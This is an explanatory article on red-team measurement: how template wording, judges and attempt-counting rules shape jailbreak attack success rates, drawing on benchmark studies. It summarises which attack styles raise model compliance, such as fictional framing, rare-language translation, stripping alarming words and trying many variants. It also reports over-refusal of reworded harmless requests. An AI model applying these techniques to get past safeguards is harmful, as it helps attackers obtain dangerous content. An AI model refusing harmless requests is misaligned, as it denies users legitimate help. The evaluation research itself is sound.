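# How the wording of attack prompts affects red-team results

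## What an attack success rate measures and where the template comes in

Red teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. An attack on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is usually text. Testers try to get the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as writing ransomware or explaining how to culture a pathogen. Asking outright seldom works on current models, so testers use jailbreaks, which wrap the request in other text, such as a fictional scene, a false claim of authority, or a half-finished document for the model to complete.

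Red teaming began mostly as a way to collect examples of failure. Much of it now produces a percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). Developers publish ASRs in their safety reports, researchers use them to show that a new attack beats an old one, and outside testers rank models by them. An ASR depends on the model, but also on how someone chose to word the text around the requests.

### One test from start to finish

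A test starts with a harmful request, which states what the attacker wants without any attack wording. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 such requests, including "Explain how to commit mail fraud." The tester puts the request into an attack template, a reusable text with a slot for a harmful request. A role-play template might describe an expert lecturing on some subject, with a slot for the subject. The tester fills the slot with mail fraud, sends the full text to the target model (the model under attack) and stores the answer. The tester then repeats this with the next request, keeping the rest of the template the same.

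A judge decides whether each answer counts as a successful attack. The judge can be a person, a simple program or another language model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the judge counts the attack as successful.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, follows this process in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. It first sends the target model 1,200 requests across twelve risk categories without any attack, which gives a baseline. An attack generator then turns each request into several attack prompts, using role play, indirection, translation and other methods. The judge receives the model's answer together with the original request, because it labels answers more accurately when it can see what the attacker wanted. The benchmark groups the labels by request category and attack type. Its final score is the difference between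 the baseline and the result under attack.

Judges differ considerably in what they count as a success. The crudest kind searches the answer for stock refusal phrases and counts a success when it finds none. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research group FAR.AI, used a much stricter judge. A language model scored each answer on how far it complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how much of a prepared list of harmful details it contained, and the answer had to pass a threshold on all three. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that the same answer can therefore succeed under one judge and fail under another.

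### Four sizes of wording change

A single harmful request can reach the model in a huge number of wordings. The differences between them come in roughly four sizes.

Formatting changes are the smallest. They alter capital letters, spacing, line breaks, or whether a template lays out its contents in JSON or XML, two common ways of structuring data. Paraphrasing goes further and replaces the sentences themselves. Both change only a text's surface form (its wording, language, style and formatting) and leave its meaning the same. A tester can apply either to the harmful request, to the template around it, or to both.

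Swapping one template for another of the same kind is a bigger change. Two role-play templates can use the same trick but differ in their characters, length and pretext. Switching to a different kind of attack is an even bigger change. An example is going from role play to a cipher, or to an invented conversation history in which the model has already complied.

These categories overlap. Translating a request into Zulu changes its surface form but not its meaning, yet Nguyen and colleagues list translation into rarely used languages as one of their eight attack methods, alongside fiction and persuasion.

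Timm and colleagues catalogued 67 basic techniques. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request and can work alone, 21 add something such as a persona or an appeal to authority, 17 transform the text or turn it into another medium, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. A tester can test a combination of techniques only after settling every detail of content and format, down to the choice between JSON and XML. The valid combinations with at most one transformation each yield more than 100 million distinct variants, of which the team ran 1,500.

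Any set of templates is thus a tiny selection, which should be made according to rules. MLCommons (2026) reached the same conclusion when building its own classification of attacks. Because one mechanism can take many surface forms, it recommends that a benchmark include several variants per category and document how they were chosen.

A tester sends the same template with every request, so the effects of its wording do not average out as the number of requests grows. Running 500 requests through one template instead of 50 gives a more stable success rate for that template, but it does not show how a slightly different template would have done.

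### What the rate is an estimate of

Suppose a team tries a new jailbreak and an older one on the same model and gets ASRs of 65% and 40%. The new attack succeeded more often in that test, but saying it is the better attack is a further claim. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) ask what would justify that claim. They compare the case to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors care about those percentages as evidence about future patients. The survival rate in the trial is an estimate of the survival rate in the whole population of patients, which is called the estimand.

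An ASR has an estimand too, though papers often leave it unstated. Chouldechova and colleagues build it from four parts. The first is a success criterion, *s*, an ideal rule that settles whether a given answer to a given request is a real failure. The second is a distribution of harmful requests, *D*, meaning the whole range of things attackers might ask for and how much weight each one gets. The third is a set of conditions, *C*: what the attacker knows, what resources the attacker has, and which attack method is in play. The last is a rule for combining attempts, which settles what it takes for a request to count as broken when the attacker tries more than once. In the simplest case, with one template *t* and one attempt per request, the estimand is

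α = Pr[ *s*( *L*(*t*(*P*)), *P* ) = 1 ], with the request *P* drawn from *D*.

Here *t*(*P*) is the request placed in the template, and *L*(*t*(*P*)) is the target model's answer to it. The tester has no direct access to *s* or *D*, so they use a judge in place of *s* and a finite list of requests in place of *D*.

The template, *t*, is one of the conditions in this expression. If the tester fixes one template, α describes the model's weakness to that template. A broader claim, such as one about role-play attacks in general, needs an average over many role-play templates, and someone has to specify which templates to include and how to weight them.

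The leaderboard's two sets of variants show how much the result depends on that specification. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 variants at random from their catalogue, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from the same techniques, with both sets spread about evenly over the 23 core strategies. They then counted the variants that succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas of risk. For Grok 4.5, the count was 63 of the 1,000 random variants (6%) and 385 of the 500 expert ones (77%). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 18 (2%) and 231 (46%). Both figures are valid, but the random one describes an attacker who combines known tricks blindly, while the expert one describes an attacker who knows which tricks tend to work.

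Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. One of them, conceptual coherence, requires that the estimands be worth comparing. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would fail this test however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same mistake in a published comparison of ASRs. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their own method against 31% for a rival on Llama 2 13B Chat. Their method drew 392 answers to each request and passed the most promising one to the judge, while the rival got only one answer per request.

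The other condition, measurement validity, requires that each ASR accurately measure its own estimand. This can fail when the test requests are not clearly harmful. A 2024 comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues used 160 "harmful" requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps, and the models complied with 31% to 52% of the set without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's ten requests on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one that would clearly violate it if fulfilled, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly acceptable. A high ASR on such a set is weak evidence about safety. A comparison can also be invalid if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

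Running the same procedure on every model does not guarantee validity. The paper's example is a benchmark whose questions leak into a newer model's training data, so the test no longer measures the same thing. Attack templates seem open to a similar problem. Timm and colleagues rewrote public jailbreaks before using them because they expected developers to have patched against the widely circulated versions. A well-known template used word for word may mostly measure whether a developer has already seen it.

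Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt red teaming done only to find examples of failure from these requirements. One real answer that explains how to build a weapon proves that the model can produce such an answer, whichever template drew it out and however many others failed first. The requirements apply once someone turns the results into a rate and compares it with another.

### One attempt or many

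Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and a full answer on the next. The ASR therefore depends heavily on the rule for combining attempts. One-shot ASR is the ASR when each harmful request gets a single attempt. Any-success ASR counts a request as broken if at least one of *K* attempts succeeds. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) lists mixing single-trial and many-trial attacks among the field's common faults.

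The link between the two is simple for a single request. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *K* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

Nguyen and colleagues work this out for an attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts (*p* = 0.01). Repeating the same attack 90 times gives a 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%, chance of at least one success, and repeating it 400 times gives a chance of about 98%.

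The formula assumes that attempts are independent and *p* is fixed, and neither is true when an attacker learns from each refusal. It also applies to only one request at a time. Nguyen and colleagues warn that using the average *p* of a whole list generally gives the wrong answer. If half the requests in a list have *p* = 0.02 and the other half can never succeed, the average is again 0.01, but the any-success ASR after 90 attempts is about 42%, because more attempts don't help with the second half. For this reason, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) lets *p* vary from request to request.

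The same effect appears in real data from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The card reports a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to divert an AI agent from its user's task by planting an instruction in material the agent reads. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended thinking on and no added safeguards, 0.56% of all attempts succeeded, or about 45 out of 8,000. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, so the same experiment can be correctly summarized as a success rate of 0.56% per attempt or 32.5% per scenario. If every scenario had been equally easy to attack, the formula would predict about 27 broken scenarios, so the successes must have clustered in the weaker ones.

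The two figures can even move in opposite directions. For Claude Mythos 5 in the same test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41% with an extra safeguard, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The drop amounts to about three successful attempts, so chance may well explain it, but a reader who saw only one figure could misjudge the safeguard's effect.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds, which measures how reliable an attack is. Under this rule, more attempts lower the rate. An attack that works 90% of the time succeeds ten times in a row only 35% of the time. The leaderboard instead counts strong variants, using a threshold of 75%, so a variant that breaks 70% of the requests in every area adds nothing to the count.

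### Three templates and five requests

The attempts in an any-success ASR can use different templates, which makes the effect of template choice hard to separate from the effect of the rule for combining attempts. In this invented example, a tester tries each of three templates once on each of five harmful requests.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Request 5 | One-shot ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
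| Template A | broken | broken | broken | refused | refused | 60% |
| Template B | refused | refused | broken | broken | refused | 40% |
| Template C | refused | broken | refused | refused | refused | 20% |

Six of the fifteen attempts succeeded, so the mean ASR over the templates is 40%. The best template, A, has an ASR of 60%. At least one template succeeded on four of the five requests, so the union is 80%, which is the any-success ASR with *K* = 3. A paper could report any of these three figures as "the" attack success rate. Labeling the figure "Top-1" would not make clear whether it was the best single template's ASR or the union, since Chouldechova and colleagues found the label used for both.

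Each figure suits a different attacker. The mean fits an attacker who picks one of these templates at random, the union fits one who tries all three on every request, and the best figure fits one who already knows that A is the strongest. Because the tester learned that A is the strongest from the same five requests, part of its lead may be luck that would not carry over to new requests. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat the best template's rate on fresh requests as a separate estimand from its rate on the requests used to pick it. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes reporting the union and the gap between the best and the mean alongside the headline number.

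All three figures also depend on how many templates the tester includes. Suppose the tester adds a template D that succeeds only on Request 5. The best rate stays at 60%, the union rises to 100%, and the mean drops to 35%, even though the model hasn't changed.

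## Prompt sensitivity in ordinary benchmarks

Much of what researchers know about wording comes from ordinary tests of language models, such as school science questions or arithmetic problems. These tests also use templates, so the tester writes an instruction and a layout once, then inserts each question. Every question has a known right answer, so testers can tell more easily than with attacks whether a change of template helped or hurt. Researchers call the effect of such changes prompt sensitivity.

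### Punctuation and paraphrase

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed the formatting of prompts but not the words. Their templates consisted of labelled fields, such as "Passage:" followed by a text and "Answer:" followed by a blank. They used a set of rules to vary the punctuation after each label, the gap between fields, the capitalization and the numbering of options (A and B, or I and II). For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten formats at random, measured the model's accuracy with each, and subtracted the lowest from the highest to get the spread.

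The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for Llama 2 13B, was 76 points. In one task, sorting passages by type of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 in a search of 320 formats per task. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

Testers cannot simply avoid bad formats, because which formats do badly varies between models. When one format beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, depending on the pair of models, compared with 50% by chance. The choice of format could also change which model looked better. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points under a different format.

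In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues tested paraphrasing rather than formatting. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write about 5,000 versions of the instructions for a set of tasks, removed the faulty ones by hand, and ran the rest on up to 16 open models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction lowered Flan-T5-large's score by an average of 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

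They also measured how similar the model rankings were across paraphrases, using Kendall's *W*, which equals 1 when every paraphrase gives the same ranking and approaches 0 when the rankings are unrelated. *W* ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on fifteen harder ones.

Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that testers should use many paraphrases and choose a summary score that fits their purpose. A company building one product can search for the best instruction and keep it, so the best score matters, provided the company confirms it on fresh questions. Someone describing a model in general should report the average. These scores can differ widely. On a rhyming task, Vicuna 13B scored 74% with its best instruction and 15% on average. Red-teamers face the same choice between the best template and the mean. PromptEval, another 2024 project, estimates the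 whole distribution of scores across prompts from fewer runs.

An overall score can also hide changes in individual answers. If one template gets question 1 right and question 2 wrong, and another does the reverse, both score 50%. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, therefore measured sensitivity question by question. They wrote twelve prompts for each of four datasets, in four styles: plain input, role play, emotional appeal, and instructions about the output. A question's sensitivity is the share of prompt pairs in which one prompt gets a right answer and the other a wrong one. If *k* of *n* prompts succeed, that share is

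*k*(*n* − *k*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2].

With twelve prompts there are 66 pairs, so a question the model gets wrong under one prompt has a sensitivity of 11/66, or 0.17. A question it gets wrong under six has the maximum sensitivity of 36/66, or 0.55. A question it always gets right or always gets wrong has a sensitivity of zero.

Higher-scoring models were not always less sensitive by this measure. On a programming test, GPT-4o averaged 80% with a sensitivity of 0.15, while Llama 3 70B averaged 71% with a sensitivity of 0.07. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, three smaller models were most sensitive on the questions where they assigned a relatively low probability to their chosen answer.

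### How much of the effect was bad scoring

Most of these studies scored answers by fixed rules. One common rule checks whether the output matches an expected string. Another checks which permitted answer the model gives the highest probability, regardless of what it writes. Both can give wrong scores when a template changes how a model expresses a correct answer. Under simple word matching, for example, "fifty years" gets only partial credit if the answer key has "50 years".

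Sclar and colleagues had already seen signs of this. When they scored by string matching, models that lost accuracy had often stopped giving any valid option. Even the stereotype example depends on the scoring rule. The jump from 4% to 83% came from comparing probabilities. String matching reversed the order of the two formats, giving 33% for the version without colons and 61% for the version with them.

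Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this explanation. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each, then had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decide whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. On the science test ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 28 points when fixed rules scored the answers and about half a point when Gemini did.

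Model rankings also became more stable. For each scoring method, the table gives the average correlation between the rankings of the same four open models under different templates. A value of 1 means identical rankings.

| Benchmark | Fixed rules | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

In a ranking of four models, swapping two adjacent models gives a correlation of 0.8, so the correlation of 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, still means that the ranking changed a good deal.

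Fixed scoring rules worked about as well as a model judge on the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the scoring program could recognize equivalent expressions. The correlation was about 0.96 with either method. Newer models being steadier doesn't explain the improvement from the model judge either, because the judge also cut the standard deviation for Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, from 14 points to 1.8.

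Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. That is convincing for average scores, but less so for single questions. Three students checked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. At least one template changed the verdict for 27% of the questions overall and 48% on GPQA Diamond. Even on ARC-Challenge, 14% of the sampled questions changed verdict, but Gemma 2's overall accuracy hardly moved because the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

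A later study, *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), also used a model judge and found much larger effects. It gave eight open models about 20 rewordings of each problem. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Phi-4 answered 93% of the problems correctly in their original wording but only 38% correctly in every version.

The second figure is less alarming than it looks because it requires success on every version, so it falls with each version added. With 20 versions and an independent 95% chance of success on each, it would be 36%.

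The effect depended on the type of rewording. Breaking a problem into smaller questions made 49% of the previously correct answers wrong, while adding whitespace made 12% wrong. However, splitting up a problem is a large change to count as rewording, and only a language model checked that the right answer stayed the same. No one compared the judge's verdicts with a human's.

The eight models largely agreed on which types of rewording hurt performance most, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. Sclar and colleagues found near-chance agreement, but the two studies compared different things. Some broad kinds of change may make a problem harder for nearly every model, while the best punctuation differs from one model to the next. If attacks behave similarly, some templates will be strong against most models, but the effects of their finer details will be hard to transfer between models.

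### What happens inside the model

The studies above compare answers, whereas Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked at how the words of a question combine to produce an answer. They tested 50 open models with five templates that differed only in details such as letter case and separators.

Their method hides words and records what happens to the log-odds of the right answer, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability the model gives it. Call this value *v*. For two words *a* and *b*, the interaction is

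*v*(*a* and *b*) − *v*(*a* alone) − *v*(*b* alone) + *v*(neither).

An interaction between two words is the part of their effect that appears only when both are present. In "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, neither word carries that meaning alone. The same calculation extends to larger groups of words, and all the interactions add up to the model's original output.

In one example, the model had to pick which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched its choice from the right option to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", which is central to the question, fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

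Across the whole set, when two templates led to different answers, about half of the important interactions changed sign and fewer than 7% stayed roughly the same. Most were unstable even when the answer did not change. This doesn't prove those answers were close to changing, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out.

Fine-tuning on instructions, larger model size and worked examples in the prompt all reduced the instability. So did a dense architecture, which uses all of the model's parameters on every input instead of routing it to a few specialized parts. The improvement was mainly in interactions among a few words, while those among many words remained unstable. This may be partly because an interaction among *k* words combines 2^*k* separate outputs, and small changes in them can add up. The study therefore shows more about where the instability occurs than about what causes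 it.

### Results on recent models

Some checks from 2026 found that rewording had little or no effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested which problem a model would deal with first. None of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable shift on 262 reworded questions that had passed screening by two other models. *PersistBench* (2026) tests for failures in how models use stored memories about a user, including letting them leak into unrelated topics. Paraphrasing 50 test cases moved the leakage rate from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro, the latter a difference of only four cases.

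Formatting alone can still matter when a task is hard for a model. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same invented facts as plain text, prose, a bulleted list or a table. Recall stayed near perfect until the text reached roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Beyond that, accuracy fell sharply and depended on the format. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between formats. No format was consistently the best.

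An awkward prompt template can also lead evaluators to badly underestimate a model on an easy task. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions in one legal classification task when the prompt followed the benchmark's standard format with worked examples. With a simpler prompt, it answered "yes" to 45.5%, close to the correct share of about half, and got 93% of the answers right.

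A model's accuracy can be much higher than its consistency across rewordings. *FormInv* (2026) tested nine models on mathematical theorems restated in equivalent ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 86% of the time but consistent across restatements for only half of the theorems, while DeepSeek V3 was right 96.4% of the time and consistent for 82% of the theorems.

Models' memorization of the original test questions may explain part of such gaps, but it can't explain all of them. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found many cases where a model failed the original wording and got a paraphrase right.

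Tests of behaviour resemble red teaming more than tests of knowledge do. *MemToC* (2026) measured how often small open models kept to their own answer when a software tool returned a wrong one. Across three wordings of the question, that rate varied by 7 to 15 points within a single model, as much as most differences between models. Qwen2.5 7B ranked first under one wording and last under another.

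### From wrong answers to refusals

The lesson about scoring applies most directly to red-teaming. A judge that searches for stock refusal phrases is a fixed rule like those Hua and colleagues criticized, and a template that makes a model refuse in unusual words can raise the measured ASR without eliciting any harmful content. A model judge avoids that mistake, but judging harm is harder than comparing an answer with a key, and safety judges make errors of their own.

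Refusals may also be more sensitive to wording than ordinary answers because they involve a yes-or-no decision. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label work tasks by their exposure to automation, shows how a cut-off magnifies small changes. Rewording the instructions switched 11% to 16% of tasks between "exposed" and "not exposed", but on a graded scale 96% to 98% of tasks stayed within one step of their original label.

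A small change in wording matters more when the model is already close to the boundary between refusing and complying. Suppose a new wording adds 1 to the log-odds that a model complies with a harmful request. That would raise a compliance rate of 0.7% to 1.9%, but a rate of 50% to 73%. A model probably refuses a bare request for help with a serious crime almost every time, so paraphrasing the request would do little. A good attack template brings the model closer to the boundary, where the template's exact wording could matter a lot. This fits what Zhuo and colleagues found about low confidence, but their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, not refusals.

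Other benchmark results carry over less well to red-teaming. Benchmark studies try to keep the meaning of a question fixed, so they mainly cover formatting and paraphrase. An attack template usually adds a false pretext or a fictional scene, which changes what the model is being asked to do. Developers also train models to refuse, sometimes against known attack wordings, whereas a model's failure on a reworded arithmetic problem is usually an accident.

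The biggest difference between ordinary benchmarks and red-teaming is that an attacker chooses the wording on purpose. Sclar and colleagues limited their formats to ones that a "non-adversarial user" might plausibly pick. For such users, the average over templates is a sensible summary, and gains and losses on different questions can cancel out. An attacker can ignore failed attempts, so an attack succeeds even if the model refuses a request under eleven templates and complies only under the twelfth.

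Sclar and colleagues made two small formatting changes in a row to benchmark prompts and checked whether accuracy kept moving in the same direction. It did in 32% to 34% of cases, about the 33% expected by chance. If attack templates behaved the same way, an attacker would do better to try many different versions than to keep making small changes to one.

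## Rewording the harmful request while keeping its meaning

Many tests send a model the harmful request without an attack template. Safety benchmarks usually contain one wording of each request, most often a blunt English command. Rewording the requests tends to change a model's overall attack success rate only a little, but it can change the outcome for individual requests.

### Early results from SORRY-Bench

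In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) collected 440 harmful requests, wrote them all as commands, and made 20 variations of each. Six variations used different writing styles, such as slang or technical terms, five were translations, five used persuasion techniques, and four used codes, including Morse. They tried the variations on eight models from 2023 and 2024.

Turning the command into a question changed the attack success rate (ASR) by −13 to +2 points, depending on the model. Using technical terms raised it by 8 to 19 points on all eight models.

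Translation could help or hurt the attacker. In Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi, Gemma 7B's ASR rose from 18% to between 73% and 78%, while Mistral 7B's fell from 67% to between 9% and 39%. Mistral 7B was probably too weak in these languages to give useful help. GPT-4o's ASR changed by at most 4 percentage points in any of the five languages.

Persuasion produced the largest increases in compliance. GPT-4o complied with 30% of the plain requests but 95% of those with a false pretext. However, a false pretext adds content to the original request, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of wording alone.

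### The same request in five wordings

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, kept to changes that should leave the meaning alone. They took 370 requests from two public benchmarks, HarmBench and AdvBench, and sent each one to five models in five wordings:

- the original English
- a paraphrase, made by machine-translating the request into a distant language such as Japanese or Finnish and back again
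- a Chinese translation
- a mixture, with an English sentence structure and Chinese noun phrases
- an indirect version, which turns the request into a hypothetical or roundabout question

The easy way to reword a harmful request is to ask a chatbot, but safety-trained chatbots tend to refuse or tone the request down. Some earlier studies had the target model reword the request as part of the test. If the attack then fails, the tester can't tell whether the model recognized the harm or just reworded the request badly.

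Zhou and colleagues therefore prepared every wording in advance and sent identical text to all five models. They used machine translation for the paraphrases and the Chinese versions, and a rule-based program combined with translation for the mixtures. These tools have no safety training, so they cannot refuse. The indirect version required more rewriting than these tools could do, so the team used the language model DeepSeek-V3 with instructions that suppressed refusals.

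Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each answer contained usable harmful content. None of the target models came from Claude's developer, Anthropic. A person also labelled 185 of the answers, and Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.86, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

The table gives the ASR for each of the models, which date from 2024 or 2025. The last column gives the any-success ASR, which counts a request as a success if any of its five wordings succeeded.

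| Target model | Original wording | Range over the four rewordings | At least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 7.3% to 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 4.3% to 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 10.8% to 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 6.5% to 14.3% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 6.8% to 20.0% | 25.1% |

No rewording consistently raised the attack success rate (ASR). Of the 20 comparisons with the original wording (four rewordings on five models), six showed a statistically reliable difference, and in five of those the rewording lowered the ASR. The sixth was GPT-4o mini with requests in Chinese, where 24 requests that had failed now succeeded and 2 that had succeeded now failed. The comparisons could easily have missed modest effects, because typically only about 26 of the 370 requests changed outcome between two wordings.

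The rewordings mainly changed which requests succeeded. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the original wording had the highest ASR of the five, but only a little over half of the requests that succeeded in at least one wording succeeded in the original. Across the five models, 5% to 13% of requests failed in the original wording but succeeded in another.

Random variation between attempts seems to explain little of this, since sending the original wording five times to two of the models produced no new successes. Different wordings also often succeeded on the same requests. If success in one wording had been independent of success in the others, 26% to 58% of requests would have succeeded at least once, depending on the model. The actual range was 12% to 28%, because some requests succeeded in several wordings and many in none.

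The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro also depend heavily on what the judge counts as a success. The model refused 71% of the original requests and only 59% of the Chinese ones, but the share of harmful answers fell from 15% to 8%. If the judge had counted every non-refusal as a success, translation would have appeared to make the model less safe. The study's limit of 256 tokens per answer may have contributed to the drop in harmful answers, because it could cut off a long answer before any harmful content appeared.

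Zhou and colleagues point out that three of the four rewordings share the same translation machinery. Their results are therefore better evidence about machine translation between English and Chinese than about rewording in general. The shared machinery may also partly explain why the wordings overlapped, in which case a more varied set might have broken more requests. The indirect version, which used no translation, broke 1% to 5% of requests that the original had not, on the three models for which the paper gives a figure. Translation therefore can't explain the whole effect.

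### Harmless requests that become refusals

Rewording can also make a model refuse a harmless request. Zhou and colleagues repeated their procedure with 250 safe requests from XSTest, a benchmark of questions that sound dangerous but aren't. Depending on the model, between 6% and 18% of these requests got an answer in the original wording but a refusal in at least one other. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate, 18%, compared with 6% for harmful requests that became successful when reworded. That comparison is rough because the two sets of requests cover different topics.

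Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, examined harmless requests on a larger scale. They took 2,000 risky-sounding requests from three benchmarks and generated five close rewordings of each. After filtering, they had about 10,000 texts. For each text that a model refused, they found the five most similar texts that it had answered.

Their main measure, the confusion rate, is the share of refusals with an average score of at least 0.75. The score compares each refused text with its answered neighbours on three things: how far the representations of their words differ, how far the model's word-by-word probabilities differ, and how much more predictable one text is to the model than the other.

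Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the texts, but their confusion rates were 41% and 0.4%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that two models can refuse equally often and still differ greatly in consistency. The size of that difference is hard to interpret, because a large gap between two texts in the model's internal signals might mean either that the model treated equivalent requests inconsistently or that the requests were less alike than they seemed.

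They also report that Mistral 7B's refusals were most often confused in response to safe-looking paraphrases, at rates around 60%, compared with 28% for risky-looking ones. But the rate was only 27% for a second group of safe-looking paraphrases, which shared fewer words with the originals. Each group contained between 11 and 32 refusals, too few to support much of a conclusion.

The 6% to 18% from Zhou and colleagues is the more useful figure for the narrower question of how often rewording causes a refusal. It is also evidence against the idea that unusual wording simply weakens a model's defences, since weaker defences would not explain why harmless requests start to fail.

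### When a rewrite becomes an attack

More elaborate rewrites have much larger effects. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite harmful requests from an MLCommons benchmark in five literary or scholarly styles. One style hides the request in a cyberpunk story, and another puts it in the language of medieval theology. The researchers tested 31 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

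The original requests had an ASR of 3.84%. Rewrites in the five styles had ASRs from 36.8% for the stream-of-consciousness memoir to 64.7% for the theological version. Across models, the ASR on the rewrites ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

Galisai and colleagues describe this as a test of "stylistic robustness", in which the harmful goal stays fixed and only the style changes. However, they also place each rewrite inside an attack template that gives the model a substitute task, such as analysing the story's plot or resolving the theological debate. They design the task so that a good answer looks much like an answer to the original request. They report no results for the rewrites without these templates, so the effect of style alone is unknown.

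A rewrite can reasonably be counted as an attack if it adds a reason, a setting or a task that the original request lacked. A translation or a plain paraphrase adds none of these. The humanities rewrites add a setting and a task, so they count as attacks even if the hidden goal is the same.

In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote harmful requests in eleven emotional tones, including fearful, flattering and threatening, and tried them on 16 models. The largest increase in attack success rate was from 7.0% to 64.5%, for Llama 3.2 3B on HarmBench requests. A frightened tone doesn't change what the person wants to know, but it hints at why they are asking, and a model might reasonably take that into account.

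The 57 points also seem to reflect a change in the number of attempts. Averaged over the 16 models, no single tone had an ASR above 14% on HarmBench, compared with about 10% for the original wording. Angry, scolding and threatening tones stayed below 5%. The much higher headline figures therefore appear to count a request as successful if any of the eleven tones worked. If so, tone behaves much like the rewordings in the study by Zhou and colleagues, where the average effects are small but add up because different requests succeed with each version.

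Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue in *Intent Laundering* that public benchmarks are full of alarming expressions, such as "steal" and "without getting caught", that real attackers would avoid. After they had a model rewrite the requests without such expressions, the mean attack success rate over ten models rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench.

These figures suggest that refusals depend heavily on a few obvious words. The rewriting removed those words, but it also moved real people and institutions into invented settings, such as a game world. Fictional settings are themselves a well-known kind of attack, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from the effect of removing the words.

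### Checking that the meaning survived

A study of rewording has to show that the new text still asks for the same thing, because a model may be right to answer a request that has become vaguer or more innocent. No standard test for this exists, and the studies use checks of very different strength.

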